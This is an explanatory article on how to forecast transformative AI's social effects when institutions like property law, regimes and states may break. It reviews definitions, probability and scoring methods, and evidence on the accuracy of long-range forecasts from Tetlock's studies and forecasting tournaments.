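# Forecasting how transformative AI would change society when institutions may not last

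## What is being forecast, and why institutions complicate it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Economists, political scientists, AI researchers and specialist forecasters try to forecast how it would affect work, wealth, law, government and the balance of power between states. Their methods range from expert surveys and statistical models to written scenarios.

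Most of these forecasts depend on unstated assumptions about institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, together with the organisations that uphold it. Property law, constitutions and central banks are examples. A prediction that AI will enrich shareholders depends on courts continuing to enforce share ownership. A prediction that governments will tax the gains and pay them out to citizens depends on a working tax office, a legislature and a currency people accept. These institutions may change while AI spreads, and AI may be one of the causes. Forecasters then have to estimate both AI's effects and the condition of the society it acts on, and the two estimates are not independent.

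### How much social change "transformative" requires

The usual definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who in fact gave two. The rough one is the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one lists three developments, any of which would suffice:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
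- AI that could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself

The item about jobs describes an ability, so a laboratory could build such a system without any office changing how it works. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

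Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions then in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what counts as radical. Another required only that AI go beyond a narrow task and stop short of superintelligence, which describes its ability. Their own definition starts from "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to do so. They sort such change into three levels by its breadth and extremity. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI alters most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also produces radical shifts in the measures of human progress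 and well-being, or reverses trends that people had thought irreversible. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reached this level. Karnofsky's rough definition also belongs here, so it describes a larger change than the one electricity brought.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky was writing for, later published a note because most people who encountered his definition of transformative AI misread it, partly because they were used to hearing about a "fourth industrial revolution". The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

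According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, requires transformative AI to bring growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) of at least three to five times the historical average. The same economists used a looser description for a conference in September 2025. They asked participants to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", as they recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

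The choice among these definitions affects any forecast about institutions. Consider how likely the United States is to keep its present system of property law once transformative AI exists. The "country of geniuses" description places no limits on what society looks like. The growth definition rules out worlds in which the economy stagnates or collapses. Karnofsky's rough definition admits only worlds in which civilisation has already changed on the scale of industrialisation, which implies some institutional upheaval. Two forecasters with identical views about the world could therefore give quite different probabilities because they used different definitions. Forecasters would do better to condition on something observable about the AI, such as what it can do or how widely firms use it, and then forecast the social change.

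### Institutions, and what it means for one to last

*What Are Institutions?* (Hodgson, 2007) defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* uses the term more narrowly, treating rules and conventions as parts that an institution joins into a structure of roles, usually an organisation or a system of organisations. Driving on the left, eating with chopsticks and calling Australia "Australia" are conventions, but together they do not form an institution in this narrower sense. A forecaster needs to consider both rules and organisations, because a property code can remain law after the courts that applied it have stopped working, and a parliament can keep meeting after others have taken over the real decisions.

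The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes what makes up an institution from what sustains it. The Supreme Court of the United States is made up of judges, but it is sustained by citizens' acceptance of its authority. An institution can therefore lose its support well before its membership or rules visibly change.

Institutional stability is the chance that a named institution keeps its main rules and function over a stated period. The institution must be named because "the institution of government" could mean one government (such as Australia's present one), government as a type, or all governments together. Government as a type is almost certain to survive AI, but the present Australian government may last only a few elections.

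Political scientists have measured how much the choice of level matters. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, recorded the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime as the basic rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Iran, for example, was an autocracy throughout the period, but a monarchy until 1979 and a theocracy afterwards, and each regime had had two leaders by the time the paper was written. How long Iranian autocracy lasts therefore depends on whether one counts leaders, regimes or the unbroken run of autocratic rule.

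Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Geddes and colleagues estimate that treating the fall of a leader as the fall of a regime understates autocratic stability by about 50%. Counting only transitions to democracy overstates regime survival by 100%. If regimes actually lasted 20 years on average, the first method would give roughly 10 years and the second roughly 40.

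The same error affects claims about causes. Adam Przeworski and his coauthors had concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Their data treated successive dictatorships as one unbroken run of autocracy, so a crisis that replaced one dictatorship with another did not count as a change. Geddes and colleagues argue that the finding therefore showed only that crises do not raise the odds of democracy. A forecaster who used it to judge whether an economic shock from AI would destabilise autocracies would repeat the mistake.

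For the effects of AI, six levels come up repeatedly.

| Level | What has to last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The people now in office | An election defeat, a resignation, a removal |
| Regime | The real rules on who can rule and who influences policy | A revolution, a coup by a different group, a transition to or from democracy |
| Constitution | The highest law on how office-holders gain and use power | A new constitution, or a text that officials no longer follow |
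| State | The organisation that governs a territory | Conquest, partition, collapse of central authority |
| Property law | The rules on who may own, sell and inherit what | Abolition of private ownership in land or firms, or courts that no longer enforce it |
| Class order | The pattern of which families and groups hold wealth and status | A lasting reshuffle of who is at the top and bottom |

A break at one level need not reach the others. France has kept its 1804 civil code through monarchies, empires and republics, though legislators have amended it many times. The class order differs from the other levels because it is a pattern that no office upholds. Its survival through changes in formal institutions is called persistence.

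The institutional level that matters depends on the outcome being forecast. Property law and taxation mainly determine whether the owners of AI companies keep their profits, and a change of prime minister may have little effect on this. A head of government's ability to use AI surveillance against opponents depends on the regime and the constitution, so it could change even if property law stays the same.

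### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Forecasts about AI also conflate events that may lie decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, separates three stages. Capability exists once some system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms, states or individuals use it in products and work. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

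In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, discussed in the RAND report, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Part of that gap may reflect a real expectation that use will lag far behind ability. But Sarma and colleagues also list the gap among the effects of question wording, and it is hard to believe that researchers who had thought carefully about both questions would put the two dates seven decades apart. We cannot tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from belief and how much from wording.

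Past technologies took decades after their first use to produce measurable gains, though software spreads much faster than electric motors did. Convergence Analysis, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, adds that "adoption" may be the wrong idea if the AI consists of capable agents pursuing their own goals, since the pace would then depend on those goals and the agents' abilities.

Another date to watch is when AI's eventual impact becomes essentially guaranteed, which need not coincide with any of the three stages. Open Philanthropy suggests that the industrial revolution may have reached this point by 1810, before most of its impact had happened. If AI follows that pattern, the institutions in place during early deployment could matter more than those in place when the effects show up in statistics.

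AI capabilities have advanced quickly recently. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In December 2025 its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, as Sarma and colleagues note. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR considers its current tasks can reliably measure. Experts still differ widely on when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. In early 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories expected it within one to four years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert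 date of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

### Forecasts, projections, conditional forecasts and scenarios

People who write about the future can make several kinds of claim about the same policy, such as a tax on AI profits whose proceeds go to every citizen. A reader who mistakes one kind for another will hold the writer to the wrong standard.

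A forecast attaches a probability to an event and a date, such as a 20% chance that Germany has such a tax by 2040. A projection carries a trend or a model forward on stated assumptions. For instance, if profits grow at 10% a year and the law stays the same, the tax would raise a certain amount. Whoever makes the projection need not believe those assumptions. Much writing about AI has this form, including nearcasting, in which writers imagine the decisive events happening in a world much like today's. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a 35% chance of the tax if unemployment passes 15%. The forecaster is making a claim about how the two events are connected, but not about how likely such unemployment is. A scenario describes one possible future in detail. Planners use scenarios to test their preparations, and the future described may be quite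 improbable.

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts more like scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. They also observe that a probability alone is of limited use to a government, because officials cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They therefore recommend questions conditional on policy.

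### Putting institutions into the sum

The economists at the 2025 conference reasoned from an assumption, namely that very capable AI exists. To get from there to a probability for some social outcome, a forecaster needs the law of total probability. Write *A* for the arrival of the AI in question, *O* for the outcome and *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on for the possible states of the relevant institutions. The states must not overlap and must between them cover every possibility. Then:

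P(*O* | *A*) = Σ P(*O* | *A*, *I*ₖ) × P(*I*ₖ | *A*)

A forecaster can calculate the probability of the outcome given AI by multiplying, for each institutional state, the probability of the outcome given AI and that state by the probability of that state given AI, then adding up the results.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probability that the public receives a broad share of the income from AI is 0.5 if present institutions continue and 0.1 if they break. If the probability of continuity is 0.7, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.38. A forecaster who took continuity for granted would have said 0.5. The overall probability falls to 0.26 if the probability of continuity is 0.4 and rises to 0.46 if it is 0.9, even though the forecaster's views about the technology and tax politics are the same.

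With these numbers, changing the probability of continuity by ten percentage points changes the forecast by four, because the two conditional probabilities differ by 0.4. If sharing were equally likely in both cases, the probability of continuity would not affect the forecast. The continuity assumption, that present institutions still work broadly as they do now, therefore does little harm to forecasts of outcomes that are about as likely with or without continuity, but a great deal of harm to other forecasts.

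"Break" also covers different events. Suppose that, of the 0.3, 0.2 is the chance that a small group captures the state and 0.1 is the chance of a revolution that redistributes wealth. If the chance of sharing is 0.02 after capture and 0.26 after revolution, the weighted average is still 0.1, and the total stays at 0.38. But evidence that made capture more likely and revolution less likely would lower the total, even if the overall chance of a break did not change. A forecaster who treats "break" as a single outcome would miss this.

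The second factor in the formula is the probability of an institutional state *given AI*. The historical survival rate of similar institutions does not measure this, because it comes from a world without such AI. Agrawal and colleagues summarise two conference papers that together show AI and institutions affecting each other. In Pascual Restrepo's long-run model, labour's share of income approaches zero, so AI disables ordinary wage taxation, one of the main institutions through which states now share income. Ben Jones treats regulatory approval as one of the bottlenecks that hold back AI-driven innovation, so existing institutions can also slow the technology that might undermine them. If the historical rate of continuity were 0.9 but AI lowered the probability to 0.7, a forecast using the historical rate would put the probability of sharing at 0.46 instead of 0.38.

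### Risk over time, and keeping score

A probability of continuity means little without a period attached. The hazard rate is the chance that something ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. If an institution has the same chance *f* of ending each year, its chance of ending at some point within *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

At 1% a year, this comes to 9.6% over a decade and 63.4% over a century. The century figure is below 100% because an institution that has ended cannot end again. By the same formula, the example's 0.7 over twenty years implies a hazard of about 1.8% a year, which is easier to compare with history.

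AI is a reason to doubt the assumption that the annual hazard is constant. If the hazard rose from 1% to 5% for a single decade of rapid deployment, the chance of a break in that decade would be about 40% instead of 9.6%. A forecaster who expects the risk to be concentrated in a few years should give each year its own hazard rate and multiply the yearly survival chances.

Researchers can judge such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.38 for shared AI income would score (0.38 − 1)², or 0.384, if sharing comes about, and 0.38², or 0.144, if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Researchers average scores over many questions because the less likely outcome will sometimes happen even when the forecaster is sound.

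A forecast about 2050 can't be scored until then, and a forecast conditional on transformative AI can't be scored unless such AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. For now, evidence about forecasting skill has to come from other long-range predictions whose dates have already passed.

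## How accurate long-range social forecasts have been

Researchers have scored very few social forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Much of the usable evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting numerical predictions from experts on politics and economics in the 1980s. He asked about several institutions that matter for forecasts about AI, including governments, regimes and state borders. Other evidence comes from published forecasts from the 1960s to the 1980s, population projections and a few recent forecasts about AI.

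### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock reported his main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Each gave probabilities for events in four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. A typical question had three possible answers, such as defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same as a share of a government's budget. Because the answers covered every possibility, Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing, which would give each answer a probability of one third.

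Tetlock divided the forecasts into short-term (one or two years) and long-term (mostly three to five years). Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reproduces the scores. The table gives them as approximate percentages, based on Tetlock's own guide to what they mean.

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasts predicted |
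|---|---|---|
| Own field, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Own field, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Outside own field, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Outside own field, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Accuracy was low for forecasts one or two years ahead and only slightly lower for those three to five years ahead. Specialist knowledge of a country helped a little with the shorter-range forecasts and hardly at all with the longer-range ones.

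For changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, the experts struggled to beat a forecaster who simply assumed the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in a chosen set of past cases. Reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, reject the popular version of the result, in which the experts predicted no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

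The book had almost no evidence about forecasts beyond five years. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and no 25-year ones. Many people also believe that the book proved such forecasting futile, and Tetlock encouraged this himself. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he said that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" and that nobody had shown an ability to predict anything but the obvious ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy checked the scores and found a smaller decline than "toward chance" suggests.

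Tetlock's later work, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions that closed within six months. It identified superforecasters, a small group with unusually good records. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at putting the correct answer above 50%. Superforecasters were much better than chance that far ahead, and did about as well as they did four months before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but extrapolating from one year to twenty on this evidence is guesswork.

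### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock also asked small groups of experts some longer-range questions, more or less as a sideline. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new states), about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in borders and secession. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be checked in 2022.

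For the nuclear questions, forecasters estimated how likely each listed country was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. Only the 1997 group answered the border questions, which were about whether a country would lose territory to a secessionist movement or whether its boundary with a neighbour would move, by force or by agreement. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

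Those base rates depend heavily on the reference class, the set of cases used to calculate them. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which nobody expected to build a bomb, and kept 21 plausible candidates on each list. If they had included all of the world's 200 or so states, the same nuclear tests would have given a base rate between 1% and 2%. Forecasters who estimate how often constitutions or property regimes fail must also choose a reference class, and their choice affects the answer just as much.

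Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always gave change a probability of zero, and the other always gave it the true base rate for that period. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so beating the second rule takes some skill. The table shows mean Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Always predict no change | Always predict the true base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
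|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts were clearly better than non-experts at forecasting nuclear proliferation. Their mean Brier score across all periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for non-experts, and at 25 years their error was about half that of the base-rate rule. Experts gave higher average probabilities than non-experts to the countries that tested a weapon within 25 years (72% against 52%) and lower ones to the countries that did not (9% against 13%), so they were not simply giving every country a higher probability. When experts put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of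 the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

Expertise brought no such advantage on borders. Experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference well within chance. Error also grew 2.5 times as fast as it did for proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base-rate rule's at ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. They had some ability to tell risky borders from safe ones, but on average they gave less than even odds to the changes that happened. Borders that later changed had received an average 25-year probability of about 40%, compared with 14% for those that did not.

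Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind nuclear proliferation differs from the science behind border changes. Nuclear engineering determines what a country must do to build a bomb, and a weapons programme takes years. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Political scientists have no comparable list of required steps for a secession. Most institutional changes that AI might bring look more like secessions than bomb programmes, so the border results are the more relevant half of the study.

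Border forecasts were also too low on average at every horizon. The average forecast probability of change was about 7% over five years and about 20% over 25 years, while change occurred in 10% and 23% of the questions, respectively. Tetlock and colleagues describe only the five-year shortfall as statistically significant, although the interval they report for 25 years also excludes zero. Forecasters somewhat overestimated the 25-year risk of proliferation, however, so the data do not support a general rule that experts underestimate change.

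Forecasters can also underestimate how risk accumulates. At a constant hazard rate, a 20% chance of change in five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave a probability of at least 10% for the first five years gave later figures lower than a constant rate implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number or believed that the danger would pass. Proliferation experts came closest to the constant-rate figures.

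The mean of many forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual forecast in both subjects at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years. This suggests that much of the disagreement about distant events was noise, since averaging cancels random errors but adds no information that the group lacks.

#### How much weight the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were tiny and the measure of expertise was crude. Forecasters worked fast, at about one country a minute. They also had to use a scale with steps of 0.1 and round anything below 0.05 down to zero, so someone who thought a border had a 4% chance of moving recorded zero. Overall, 65% of judgments were zero.

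The small number of events limits the evidence even more than the small number of people. The 12% for nuclear status represents five changes among 42 questions, but these came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists. Three of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, two involved Russia and two involved Serbia. The statistical tests nevertheless treat each question in each period as a separate observation, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. If North Korea's government had given up its programme, the experts' advantage would have been much smaller.

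Sceptics can also object to the choice of questions. To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving variables, which had to change in fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. They reply that the experts still won on hard cases alone, such as the three countries that tested weapons together with Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The experts therefore did more than recognise that Sweden would not build a bomb. The larger objection is that the study covers slow-moving variables in a fairly calm period, so it has no data on how people forecast when many institutions change at once.

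Someone who always expects present institutions to continue can build up an excellent forecasting record and keep it until the first collapse. Forecasts of nuclear war show a similar problem. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear use in combat within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. No nuclear war broke out, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73.

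For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. Suppose a government falls after one forecaster gave this a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. The second forecaster's Brier score is not much worse (0.98 against 0.81), but the logarithmic penalty is twice as large (4.6 against 2.3). Logarithmic scoring therefore penalizes forecasters heavily for neglecting rare disasters, but only after one has occurred.

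Two forecasters can also earn the same score when only one of them has misjudged an institution. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. The first gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of having a bomb. The second reverses those estimates, so both arrive at 18%. The regime did survive and tested a weapon, so both would have had a Brier score of 0.67. The first was badly wrong about the regime's survival, and the second was badly wrong about the weapon. Only their separate estimates would have revealed this, and few forecasters record them.

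### Why most older forecasts have no score

Tetlock's long-range questions are unusual in having clear answers. Muehlhauser looked for other large collections of forecasts of ten years or more, hoping to learn how far a grant-maker could rely on such forecasts. He concluded that he could learn little of value from them, mainly because of how people had made and recorded them.

Some old forecasts are precise enough to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. Another, from 1977, was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Many others are too vague. A 1964 forecast was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no level of accuracy given. A 1983 forecast was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000. Scoring it would require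 deciding how big a large farm is and how many farms are significant. Current claims that AI will "concentrate power" or "undermine democracy" will be just as hard to score unless someone specifies what would count as either.

Even a precise forecast can be scored only if there are data to check it against. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Muehlhauser adds that agencies may stop measuring a variable before a forecast comes due. This probably biases the record, because statistical offices can collapse along with other institutions, so the forecasts that a collapse upsets most are among those least likely to be scored. For example, a 1985 forecast of Soviet steel output in 2000 can't be scored as written,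 because the Soviet Union no longer existed by then.

Older forecasters rarely gave probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions came true half the time did well if they had been 50% confident in each one, but poorly if they had been 90% confident. Without a simple prediction rule for comparison, a high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy.

Fye and colleagues (2013) made one of the larger attempts to score old forecasts, most of them about technology. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up meant to score at least 400 long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some strange verdicts. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 in registered employment in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was only slightly higher, at 58.5%, but Mullins counted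 the forecast as wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Other forecasts did not predict an event that could be dated, such as the forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

Muehlhauser was not convinced by either study's comparisons with random guessing, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up. The overall success rates in this literature are therefore very weak evidence about whether anyone can forecast social change.

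### Population projections

Demographers have a much better record. A 1980 forecast had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion, so the forecast was about 3% or 4% too high. Most United Nations projections for 2000, going back to the late 1950s, were within about 5%.

The method explains much of this success. Demographers start with the number of people of each age and sex, apply death rates to each group, add births according to the fertility of women of childbearing age, and adjust for migration. Everyone who would be over 20 in 2000 was already alive in 1980. Birth and death rates usually change slowly. At the world level, migration cancels out and errors for different countries partly offset each other.

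The record is worse where these conditions fail. In the 1930s many American demographers expected their country's population to level off, but the baby boom followed. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russian births fell steeply and death rates rose, which the trends of the 1980s gave no reason to expect. A break in institutions can therefore upset forecasts even of variables that demographers normally predict well. For forecasts about AI, the size of the working-age population in 2045 is a fairly safe input, but no comparable method exists for projecting the share of that population in paid work, which depends on choices by firms and governments.

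### Two tests of social science

If social scientists understood how societies change, they should be able to predict small changes over a short period. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large research group led by Igor Grossmann, tested this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). Teams received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, then forecast each month of the following year. On average, the 86 teams in the first tournament did no better than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical mean or extending a straight line, and no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on earlier data.

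The forecasts began in spring 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have made the year unusually hard to predict. They were also about attitudes and moods, which can shift from month to month with little effect on any institution. The failure to predict next year's life satisfaction weakens any claim that academic knowledge of society automatically produces forecasting skill, but it does not show that nobody can predict whether a central bank will still exist in twenty years.

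Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well individual lives can be predicted in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), usually known as the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning models predicted only slightly better than a regression with four variables.

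These limits apply to individuals, and averages are often much easier to predict. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The Fragile Families result is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can forecast national unemployment or the survival of a constitution. It bears more directly on attempts to predict which workers or families AI will harm, for instance to decide in advance who should receive help.

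### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

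Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

| Result that AI systems reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
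| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so the experts did better, but neither group did well. If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible, and the experts' forecast has a score of 0.84.

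Forecasts about climate technology erred in the opposite direction, expecting too much progress. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. That pattern alone is weak evidence that the experts knew more.

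The carbon-capture question concerned deployment, so its answer depended on how many plants companies built and ran as well as on whether the machines worked. The comparison with AI is loose, because AI does not need such a plant at each customer's site. Still, the same forecasters underestimated what one technology could do and overestimated how much another would be used, and a general tendency to underestimate technological change cannot explain both errors.

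Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which favoured those rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

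The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on distant risks to trust, but it found no correlation between participants' scores on the near-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The results so far therefore give little reason to favor high estimates over low ones, or the reverse.

Forecasts from a later survey proved wrong sooner. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how well the best system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey. One reader commented that the set held only 15 problems. Four earlier models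 had each solved one, covering three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that none of those models had solved. This makes the jump in ability look smaller, but the experts were forecasting the best single system's score, and their forecasts were clearly too low.

AI systems may themselves become better forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The competition's questions closed within months, so for now the success of these systems is evidence only about short-range forecasting. Developers can test a system on older questions by showing it only the data available at the time, but a 25-year test would need a model that had learned nothing about the following 25 years.

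The tournament's resolved questions covered AI benchmarks, other measures of AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute does not list AI's effects on jobs, income or government among them. Its expert panel has forecast some effects of this kind. The median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies in 2026, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. That question is still open. The tournament's questions about labour-force participation in rich countries and software's share of the American economy resolve in 2030. Scoring them will require national statistical offices to keep measuring employment and output much as they do now.

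## Why social change resists prediction, and how far the reasons reach

The experts in Tetlock's study predicted border changes over 25 years only slightly better than if they had used a base rate. Better methods might improve on that, but several philosophers and social scientists have argued that no method could predict certain kinds of social event. The five arguments that bear on institutions concern new knowledge, new concepts, hidden opinions, the effects of forecasts, and changes in the rules people live under.

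### New knowledge and new concepts

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. He argued from two premises:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.

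Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. One of his premises was that nobody can predict future scientific knowledge, because anyone who could work out today what scientists will only learn tomorrow would already know it today.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. New knowledge can strongly shape history without affecting the outcome being forecast. The 1980 forecast of world population in 2000 came close, although demographers could not know what scientists would discover in those 20 years. People can also foresee the effect of a discovery without knowing its content. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. It did so for decades, though more slowly than he first expected. Nobody in 1965 knew the manufacturing methods that would make this possible.

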